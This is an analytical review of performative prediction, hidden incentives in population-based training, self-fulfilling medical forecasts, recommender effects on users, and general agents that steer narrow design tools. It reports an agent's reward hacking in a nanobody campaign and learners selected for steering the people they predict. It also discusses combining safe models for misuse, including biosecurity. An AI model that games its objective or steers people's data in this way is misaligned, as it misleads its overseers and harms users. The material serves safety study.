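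Calling an output "advice" does not show how much authority it has in practice, so somebody has to measure how reviewers respond. The evidence does not support a general rule that people accept whatever a computer recommends. Google's operators had to act on instructions as often as every 15 minutes, which left little time to investigate each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, face no career penalty for doing so, and see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. It also recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Managers could keep testing reviewers after training by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation, with the plant's local controls set to block it, and recording how often the reviewer catches it before the controls do.

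## When the effects of the output come back into the score

People who act on a prediction can change whether it comes true. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a higher interest rate. The larger payments make default more likely. If the bank then checks its forecasts against what borrowers did, or trains its next model on their records, its own forecast has helped to produce the data. The feedback path is

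prediction → interest rate → default → score

Predictions that influence their own targets are called performative. Many forecasts are performative because people act on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that stops being the fastest once many drivers follow the advice to take it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that every prediction about people is performative, which is too broad, since a forecast that nobody acts on doesn't affect its target.

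### Retraining on data that the model helped to create

Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with weights θ. The model's average loss after deployment, which they call its performative risk, is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ measures the error of the model's prediction. The weights appear twice because they determine the predictions and also affect the data.

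When a deployed model becomes less accurate, developers usually retrain it on newer data. In the formal version, each round finds the weights that best fit the data produced by the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if this procedure returns the same model.

A simple case from their proofs shows what can happen. The model outputs one number, θ, and the average outcome is 1 + εθ, where ε measures how strongly people respond. With squared error as the loss, the best fit to any fixed set of data is its average, so each round of retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ. Starting from a prediction of 0:

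| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4 | 15 |
| Long run | Settles at 2 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When ε is 0.5, the prediction's distance from 2 halves in every round. When the prediction is 2, the average outcome is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the prediction is right and retraining changes nothing. But the average outcome would have been 1 if the model had predicted 0. Half of the final value comes from the prediction's influence, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this.

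When ε is 1, the average outcome is always 1 higher than the prediction, so no stable model exists. When ε is 2, a prediction of −1 would be stable, but from any other starting point, each retraining doubles the distance from −1.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that changing the weights by some distance shifts the data by at most ε times that distance, and that the loss is smooth and curved enough, as measured by constants β and γ respectively. Retraining then converges to a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β, but can fail to converge when ε is at or above γ/β. For the squared error in the example, γ/β is 1.

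Retraining can also fail because the predictions oscillate rather than grow endlessly. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A route planner could behave like this if it predicted a road would be clear, sent everyone down it, learned that the road was busy, and sent everyone elsewhere.

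### Learning from people and steering them

A stable model does not always have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, an event happens with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ. (The full example has a second, mirror-image group of cases, which gives the same results.)

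| Model | θ | Predicted probability | Actual probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Lowest loss | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The model with the lowest loss overstates the probability. Its prediction of 83.3% raises the true probability to 76.7%, and an event that is closer to certain is easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the overstatement raises it.

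Retraining doesn't find this model because each round compares candidates on the same data, so no candidate gets credit for the change it would have caused. In their review of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of lowering the loss "learning" and "steering". *Performative Power* (2022) applies the distinction to firms. A firm with little influence over people can only learn from the data they produce, while a firm with a lot of influence can steer them towards producing data it prefers.

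A feedback path is therefore not enough to show that a training process selects for influence. Repeated retraining can change outcomes a lot, as it did in the first example, without ever favouring a model because it changes them. But if a company deploys several models and judges each on the data that followed its own predictions, a model can be selected because it steers people well.

The size of the output's effect on the data also matters. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for suitable losses, the stable model and the lowest-loss model are close together when the data depend only weakly on the model. If an app has a few hundred users who mostly ignore it, steering them would improve its score very little.

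### Adding an outer loop without changing the score

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a change of training method can make a system start steering. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's input data that its own behaviour causes. They define the state of an incentive as follows:

- It is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
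- It is revealed if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is hidden if the learner acts as though it were absent, and would do so even with unlimited capacity and training.
- It is pursued if the learner really does behave that way.

An engineer can rule out an incentive by checking a causal diagram for a path to the score, but can't use this check to predict whether a given training method will reveal one.

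The first test asks a learner to predict two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the intended prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first makes the second zero at the next step. If both normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25.

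Ordinary training passed this test. It adjusts each prediction to fit the numbers that have just arrived, which pulls both predictions towards zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and randomly changes the copies' settings, such as how fast they learn. With large populations, learners often ended up predicting more than 0.5. The score was still squared error, but population-based training compared learners whose data already reflected their own earlier predictions. Any learner that had drifted above 0.5 therefore scored better and was more likely to be copied.

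The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The designers want the learner to optimise only the current reward, so defecting is the correct behaviour in this test. The ordinary algorithm, set to ignore future rewards, learned to defect. Adding population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and short intervals.

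The learner cooperated even when the interval between comparisons was a single step, too short for the outer loop to measure any later benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a higher reward when the comparison takes place. To support this, they tested Q-learning, which had no outer loop but could pick up the same correlation. Given a special starting point, it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though without that starting point it always learned to defect. An engineer therefore cannot rule out the problem just by checking that there is no outer loop.

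### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then raises the next reward of the learner that replaces it, and gains no advantage over its rivals. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. With ten learners and one-step intervals, however, cooperation was still as high as 20%.

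They also built a simple simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user increases that type of user's interest in the topic. Users whose interests match the top article become more likely to return, so the mix of users changes as well. The recommender learns to predict which article each user will click.

The simulation's rules guarantee that users' interests and the user base will change, so Krueger and colleagues measured how much faster or further they changed with population-based training. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. The extra shift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so a test on a weak recommender could have wrongly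 suggested that it generally reduces shift.

Here, context swapping did not significantly reduce the shift under population-based training, and it made learning harder without population-based training. The copies of the environment had diverged, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. In the two simpler tests, the copies had stayed similar enough for a learner to move between them without relearning its task.

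Krueger and colleagues argue that designers who manage incentives can discourage broad classes of strategy "without knowing their exact instantiation". For example, a designer might discourage every strategy that depends on changing users' preferences, without listing the posts that could change them. Scope claims rely on the same kind of reasoning, which the two simple tests support. Swapping removed a learner's reward for investing in its own future data, so the designers didn't have to predict which learner would find this strategy or how.

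Krueger and colleagues did have to know a lot about the training process, including which comparisons it made, how long each learner stayed in one place and what correlations it could exploit. The recommender shows that a method that is sound in principle can still fail in a slightly richer setting. They also note that a recommender with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

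### Medical predictions that look accurate because of the treatment

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by its accuracy after doctors have begun to use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) explains how this practice can make a harmful model look successful.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital decides to reserve radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients who are likely to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would have benefited.

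Invented numbers show the effect on the model's apparent quality. Suppose each group has 100 patients, and the hospital used to treat everyone:

| | Survive when everyone is treated | Model's prediction | Survive under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 40% | 20 |
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70% | 70 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months. A standard measure of how well a model separates patients is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from about 0.65 to 0.75, because the gap between the two groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

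The model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies, gets worse. It predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. Retraining would correct the number without helping the patients. The new model would predict 20% and 70%, and the hospital would make the same treatment decisions. The next year's results would then match the predictions, so the harmful model would be stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense.

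Good calibration both before and after deployment is not reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model stays well calibrated only if it leaves treatment decisions unchanged or changes them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that improves care must therefore lose some calibration.

Whether a rise in AUC is good news depends on how the hospital treated patients before and whom it treats now:

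| New policy | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk | Treated no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treated everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with the best outlook | Treated no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with the best outlook | Treated everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

A useful model for predicting heart attacks should lead doctors to treat the people it rates as high risk. If the treatment works, fewer of them will have heart attacks, and the model will look worse at telling high-risk people from the rest.

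The deaths in the radiotherapy example are side effects of a policy based on survival forecasts, and nothing selects a model for causing them. But if the hospital tried several such models and kept the one whose AUC rose the most, it would favour the harmful models in a setting like the last row.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from patient data, and they assume two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. But the situation is realistic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating people with a poor outlook. They say the best test is to randomly choose which clinicians have access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes. Such a trial measures survival directly, so the model cannot pass it just by making its own forecasts come true.

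### How feed algorithms change users

Recommenders can change people's opinions as well as the choices that determine what they see later. The best recent evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised experiment run independently of X. In the summer of 2023, the researchers assigned active US users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of recent posts from accounts they followed, for about seven weeks. The main sample had 4,965 people.

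Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction. The overall shift in opinions was small but statistically clear, at 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of those who switched regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Switching had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between supporters of different parties.

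Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had influenced whom people followed. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would then appear in a chronological feed as well. Among the users whose feeds the researchers could examine, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had not. This gives a route from one recommendation to later data:

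recommended post → new account followed → later posts → later clicks

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so their mathematics doesn't cover this kind of persistence. On X, however, people saw different posts under the same chronological rule depending on which feed they had used before.

The mechanism may also explain why switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. But the people who chose X's chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, which could account for some of the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. The results also apply to one platform in 2023, and most participants self-reported whether they had kept to their assigned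 feed.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) gives further evidence that the choice of ranking matters. It tested five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, in a large field experiment. It found statistically significant effects on three of its ten main outcomes: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and time spent there.

Together these experiments show that a recommender can affect users' opinions and later behaviour, but not that any company's training process selected a recommender because it shifted opinions. X's algorithm favoured posts that attracted far more likes and comments than those in the chronological feed, and the political effects may have been a by-product. To show selection, researchers would need to know which versions the company tried, how each affected users and which it kept.

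### The defence of frozen models trained offline

Many companies train a model on a fixed dataset and freeze the model before anyone uses it. During training, the model's predictions cannot change the data, so steering people does not improve its score. A comment on the post *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* makes this argument about models that learn by filling in missing parts of a file. A manipulative answer might make later predictions easier, but if it fits the current file badly, training will discourage it. *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* gives developers a related rule: if they plan to train on a prediction, nobody should look at it until the outcome is known. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues proposed relies on a similar separation between its outputs and its training data.

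The argument is strong for a single model trained once on data that no earlier model has influenced. It shows that training did not reward steering, but not that the model will never steer anyone. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* gives reasons for caution. The analyst may have overlooked a useful strategy, and some behaviours are simple enough to arise by chance. Participants in these discussions also worry that a very capable model could work out that some predictions are self-fulfilling, though none of them offered an experiment showing a model doing so.

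Companies usually train more than one model, however, and the dataset for the next one often records how people responded to the last. Suppose a news app records each post it recommends and the user's clicks over the following month. A developer then trains a new model offline to choose the posts that led to the most clicks. Nobody has used the new model yet, but the records already include what users clicked after earlier posts changed their opinions. The model can therefore learn to recommend posts that shift opinions in ways that lead to more clicks. The defence works only if the developer knows that the scores in the dataset leave out such effects, and training offline does not guarantee that they do.

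The effects of a recommender's output can also come back into the score when a company chooses between frozen versions, as in the earlier example of the manager who kept whichever recommender earned more clicks. The company can repeat this choice over many rounds. Suppose it trains ten recommenders offline, and all of them predict 70% of clicks correctly on old records. It then tests each one on a separate group of users for a month. One happens to narrow its users' interests, which makes their clicks easier to predict, and its accuracy rises to 74%. The company keeps that version, trains ten variants of it and repeats the test. It is then doing by hand what population-based training did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. They call hiding incentives through offline training "potentially brittle" for this kind of reason.

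How much selection this produces depends on how the company runs its tests. In the experiments, large populations and short intervals made the problem worse. A firm that automatically tests hundreds of variants each week has many more chances to select for steering than one that compares two versions a year. With so few comparisons, random differences between groups of users may also hide any advantage. The evidence for this reply is limited to small simulations, and nobody has published a case in which a company's choice of versions demonstrably favoured a model for changing its users.

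A company could weaken the effect by regularly reassigning users to different versions, so that no version is judged mainly on people it has already changed. This is a form of context swapping, which failed in the simulated recommender, so it should be tested before anyone relies on it. The company could also score every version on new users, whom no version has influenced. Results from X suggest that these should be people who have never used the algorithm, because switching it off for existing users does not undo the changes in whom they follow.

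## Narrow models used as tools by general agents

A company that tests several recommenders and keeps one adds a further round of selection after training. A general agent, usually built on a language model, can make a similar selection within a single task. Some of the programs it calls are narrow optimisers. The agent chooses their inputs, compares their outputs and acts on the output it rates highest.

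### A tool call, step by step

Suppose the owner of a delivery business tells an agent to cut next month's costs, and the agent can call a route planner.

1. The agent turns part of the goal into a request that the planner accepts, such as a list of stops and an instruction to minimise driving time.
2. The planner searches the map and returns the quickest route.
3. The agent checks the route against things the planner ignores, such as wages and parking fines. It may change the request and call the planner again.
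4. The agent chooses one of the routes and sends it to a driver.

The planner optimises only in the second step. The agent also selects, both when it writes the request and when it chooses among the answers, and it selects for low costs, which the planner has no variable for. This makes the agent an outer optimiser, one that uses another optimiser's whole search as a single step in its own. The path from its decisions to its goal is

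request → route → driver's working day → monthly costs

If costs fall when drivers skip their breaks, the agent may keep choosing routes that leave no time for them. The planner still minimises driving time, and nothing in its code or training refers to breaks. Drivers' rest was always within the planner's reach, but the agent's choices bring it into the whole system's optimisation scope. An agent that accepts the first route adds much less selection, so the size of the effect depends on how the agent works as well as on its goal.

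### Choosing the answer by choosing the weights

A small example shows how much control a request can give the caller. A tool has three options, each with two scores: A (3, 0), B (0, 3) and C (2, 2). The caller supplies two weights. The tool multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and returns the option with the highest total.

| Weights | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Tool returns |
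|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 2 | B |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 4 | C |

The tool's specification holds in every row, and an engineer could prove that it always will. But the agent can get whichever option it wants by choosing a single number, w. With weights w and 1 − w, the tool returns A when w is above 2/3, B when w is below 1/3, and C in between.

The interface can limit this control. A fourth option, D (1, 1), scores worse than C on both criteria, so the tool will never return it if the weights have to be positive. If the tool also accepts negative weights, the agent can set them to (−1, −1), and D gets the highest total, −2. An agent that can edit the list of options can get D by deleting the other three. If the designers fix the weights at (1, 1) and the list at A, B and C, the tool always returns C, and the agent can only accept or reject it.

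An agent can also select for something that the tool doesn't score. Suppose a tool returns a different design each time, and 5% of its designs have a property that its score ignores. An agent that asks for 50 designs has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of getting at least one with that property. Someone who tested the tool by examining a single design would have only a 5% chance of seeing it.

### Agents that write the objective

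The best-documented examples come from protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. Narrow design programs search for chains that will fold into a particular shape or bind to a chosen target.

*Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, Turzo et al., 2026) describes a system that connects language models to Rosetta, a program that searches for proteins with a low estimated energy. The language model agent can add penalties to Rosetta's score, restrict which amino acids may appear in each region, adjust the protein's backbone or return to an earlier step. Each step produces 128 designs. The software keeps those that no other design beats on every measure, and the agent reads a summary before choosing its next action. This is similar to the three-option example, but with many more weights.

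In one run, the agent recognised that a design might contain too much proline, an amino acid, and decided to penalise designs with more than five prolines. But it gave the penalty a negative sign, so the new score favoured proline. Rosetta can't detect this mistake, because either sign gives a valid objective. Teneggi and colleagues found that agents often failed to notice such errors afterwards. Even the best model in their comparison, GPT-5, wrote penalties correctly only about 70% of the time. When the researchers introduced a simpler format and a script to translate it, every model succeeded at least 98% of the time. A tool can therefore optimise for the wrong thing even when the agent's goal is sensible.

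With the improved interface, the agent designed chains for eight target shapes about as well as two specialised design networks. It also inserted an unusual amino acid that those networks cannot handle, succeeding more often than a fixed procedure written by people. In the hardest of the four proteins, about 14.5% of the agent's designs succeeded, compared with none of the fixed procedure's. But the procedure represented only a scientist's first few days of work, and the evidence comes from computer predictions and simulations.

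The Virtual Lab, a project from Stanford University and the research institute Biohub, tested its designs in a laboratory. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one language-model agent led, others acted as specialists such as an immunologist, and a critic looked for errors. Their task was to modify nanobodies, small antibody fragments, so that they would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

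The agents built a pipeline from three existing tools. ESM estimated how plausible each mutation was, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the nanobody and the virus would fit together, and Rosetta estimated the binding energy. The agents then combined the results in a weighted score. The people who set the task specified the aim of binding to the new variants, and the agents chose tools and weights to pursue it.

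The work took only a few days, as Stanford University (2025) reported, and produced 92 nanobody designs. Over 90% could be made as soluble proteins, and two gained the ability to bind to new variants. John Pak, whose laboratory tested the designs, described the pipeline as creative but reasonable in Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*. Binding is an early step, and Kim and colleagues note that the nanobodies still need tests of whether they neutralise the virus and are safe. They also report that people supplied only about 1% of the project's text, but that the quality of the output depended heavily on how people framed the agendas. The 1% figure is a poor measure of people's influence, because a short instruction can redirect all the work that follows.

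### Choosing the target and extending the tool

Other agents choose what the design program designs for but don't change its score. *Latent-Y* (2026), from the company Latent Labs, describes an agent that reads the literature, chooses where on a target protein a nanobody should bind, and sends that site to a generator called Latent-X2. The agent then selects designs for the laboratory. The company reports confirmed binders for six of nine targets, with a success rate among tested designs of 1% to 28% for each of those six.

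One of these campaigns needed nanobodies that would bind to both the human and the macaque version of a protein, so that a drug could be tested in animals first. The platform had no function for designing against two versions at once. The agent wrote one from a one-line description, using special but limited access to the platform, and three of its 40 designs bound to both versions. A list of the platform's functions at the start of the campaign would not have included the most important one. Being able to write code gave the agent a much wider interface than one would expect from the task, as it did for the agents that played chess through a command line.

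In the same campaign, the agent had cut the target's structure down to a smaller model, and some of the chosen binding sites seemed reachable only because the surrounding parts were missing. Latent Labs calls this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the agent found a way to score well without achieving the real aim. A human expert noticed, and the agent added a filter to exclude such sites.

In *Agent-Guided De Novo Design of Nanobody Binders Against a Novel Cancer Target*, Zhao, Yilmaz and colleagues used one agent to recommend eight binding sites on a cancer protein, three narrow models to generate 288,000 designs for those sites, and a second agent to choose 100,000 designs to test. Laboratory screening reduced these to 116, of which 46 gave reliable measurements of binding. The second agent kept about one design in three and the laboratory kept about one in 860, so most of the selection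 came from physical tests. Of the three structural frameworks, one accounted for 45 of the 46 designs. Zhao and colleagues ran no comparison without the agents, so it is not known how much the agents contributed to the success.

The request format also limits how much of its goal an agent can convey to the tool. Most protein generators accept only certain inputs, such as a label for the overall shape. In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) built Prompteina, which accepts ordinary text. They had the same agent write specifications for several generators, using the inputs each one allowed. Prompteina beat each of the others on at least 13 of 20 targets, and scored 14% higher than the best of them on a standard measure of confidence in the predicted binding. In a laboratory test against a protein for which nobody had reported a binder designed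 from scratch, nine of 89 designs worked. The generators differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. But a text interface lets an agent ask for things that the older formats could not express.

### AlphaEvolve puts the general model inside the loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, reverses this arrangement by using a language model as a tool within an evolutionary search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the search works on computer programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. The language model changes the programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the population, and that the ranking also preserves some variety.

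The general model proposes solutions, and the evaluator determines which are kept. This gives people more control over the objective than they have when an agent writes it, provided they can express what they want in an evaluator, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

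AlphaEvolve is also hard to classify as narrow or general. Each run has one objective and one kind of output, but users can apply the same system to an unrelated task by changing the evaluator. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication. Anyone describing the system's scope therefore has to specify the evaluator and where the winning program will run. Google DeepMind can restrict which evaluators it accepts, but other people can build similar loops. An open-source version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

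### What the tools add

An agent that succeeds with tools might have succeeded without them. Seo, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VibeProteinBench* by giving five language models the same tasks with and without tools. In the engineering tasks, the models had to improve an existing protein, and in the generation tasks, they had to design a new one. A design passed only if software judged that it met every criterion.

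| Model | Engineering without tools | Engineering with tools | Generation without tools | Generation with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.7% | 60.0% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3% | 45.0% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.0% | 55.0% | 11.4% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.0% | 56.7% | 5.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.0% | 65.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Tools helped every model, but by very different amounts. In generation, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 12.4 percentage points and Qwen only half a point. Some agents used the tools badly. In 55.4% of the attempts with tools, the agent submitted a protein without checking its structure, and in 12.9% it redesigned the target instead of the protein meant to bind to it. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

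Seo and colleagues also ran two specialised programs for designing binders. BoltzGen passed 36.7% of the binder tasks, and BindCraft passed 20% of the subset it could attempt. Both outperformed the baseline language models on binder tasks, but only the agents could also attempt the engineering tasks.

Tools can also make an agent worse at its main objective. In *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?*, Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve an antibody's predicted binding while following explicit design instructions. Tools raised the share of attempts that met every instruction by about 30 percentage points, but lowered the share of designs that improved on the starting antibody by 4.2 points. When agents had no instructions and worked only from earlier designs and their scores, 42–59% of their designs beat the starting antibody without tools, compared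 with 22–38% with tools.

A likely reason is that the agents got better feedback on the instructions than on the objective. The tools measured properties such as electric charge and exposed surface area, including every property the instructions concerned, but none measured binding. Earlier designs and their scores had the opposite effect, improving binding and reducing compliance. The binding scores came from a model, so a laboratory test might give different results.

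These experiments show that a tool's contribution has to be measured with the agent that will use it. The harm a combination can do has to be measured the same way.

### Misusing models that are safe separately

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people could misuse models together even when each was safe by itself. For several kinds of harmful output, combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone. A perfectly aligned model could contribute without producing anything malicious, so a developer who checked only its outputs would find nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues recommend that red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to misuse a system, cover combinations as well as single models.

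Later work raises a similar concern about agents and specialised biological tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that researchers used to treat two risks separately: language models might give novices access to dangerous knowledge, and specialised models might help experts design more dangerous pathogens. An agent that can operate the specialised models makes these risks harder to separate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, makes much the same point, since running these tools normally takes expertise in both biology and computing.

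Some evidence suggests that agents can supply part of that expertise. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026) found that the seven agents they tested could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, and called for targeted tests of what agents can design. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models protein-design tasks with potential for misuse. Seven models refused every task, and the others' performance varied widely. Neither study shows that an agent and a tool could together produce a working weapon. But the refusals came from the agents, so they would offer no protection if a user connected the same tools to a model that didn't refuse.

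### The debate over tools and agents

People were arguing about whether to build tools or agents long before language models could call other programs. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. It would calculate which action best served some purpose, display the answer and leave the user to decide, whereas an agent would carry out the action itself. Karnofsky thought that people who warned of AI catastrophe had paid too little attention to such tools, which would let people examine a plan before anyone acted on it.

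Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. One reason is that a tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive. The operators who asked Google to automate its cooling advice are an example of this pressure. Latent Labs gives another, estimating that its agent cuts a design campaign from two weeks to five hours, though the two-week figure comes from a poll of ten experts and not from timed work. Branwen's other reason is that an agent can become more capable by choosing what to compute, which data to collect and which other programs to use.

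Branwen's argument works better for whole systems than for the narrow programs inside them. In an online discussion of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing predecessor of AlphaZero, one participant said they no longer found the argument a useful guide to such programs, because AlphaGo Zero's training gives it no reason to seek power outside the game. The protein tools ESM and Rosetta support this view, because they did not turn into agents themselves; people built agents separately and connected them to the tools.

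Karnofsky's proposal also has a problem unrelated to competition. A tool that solves an equation can do little harm, but one that returns a plan or a program may be able to do a great deal, even if it never acts. A person who can't understand the plan is not in a good position to approve it. Evidence from courts and control rooms suggests that the protection human review offers varies a lot with the reviewer.

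In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a third model called comprehensive AI services. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as creating new services. The collection could eventually do everything expected of a superintelligent agent without being one. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and a system of services need not maximise any single objective, even if each service does.

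Today's scientific agents partly fit this description, since they get much of their ability from separate tools. But when a general agent chooses every call in pursuit of one goal, the tools together serve that goal. Drexler warned that AI services could empower people with bad intentions or make dangerous agents easier to build, and that avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study. His model shows that advanced capabilities do not have to come from a single agent, but someone could still put an agent in charge of the services.

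In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for the strictest limits on systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, and for lighter rules on powerful tools that lack some of these properties. The strictest limits would therefore apply to the outer optimiser, the general agent that uses a narrow model as a tool. Without that agent, a person has to write each request and judge each answer. People can still misuse a narrow tool, but they work more slowly than an agent would.

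A rule of this kind needs a test that covers combinations. Prompteina is narrow by most definitions, and regulators could reasonably permit it. If they also permitted a moderately general agent, users could combine the two, and the result might be more capable in biology than anything the regulators had examined. AlphaEvolve poses a different problem, because its scope changes with each evaluator. A licence for a stated use, including which agents may call the tool, would handle both cases better than a permanent label of "narrow". It would also be harder to enforce, especially for software anyone can download.

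### Whether the added scope belongs to the tool

One objection is that the added scope belongs to the agent, not the tool. A calculator does the same arithmetic for an honest accountant and a fraudster, and nobody would call the calculator unsafe because of the fraudster. In the three-option example, the tool met its specification every time and the agent made the choice. On this view, safety work should concentrate on agents, and a sound argument about a narrow tool stays sound no matter who calls the tool.

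The objection is right about claims that concern the tool alone. If training never rewarded a protein model for deceiving anyone, connecting it to an agent does not change that. But developers and regulators also want to know what will happen in a deployment, which depends on both the tool and the agent. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent alone solves 10% of a set of problems, the tool run by a fixed script solves 20%, and the two together solve 60%. Removing either would lose most of the successes, so it makes little sense to credit the agent with all of them.

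Experiments that change only one part also suggest that the outcome can depend on either the tool or the agent. When Prompteina's developers kept the agent and changed the generator it used, the quality of the designs changed. When Cai and colleagues offered the same kinds of tools to different models, some refused the work and others did it.

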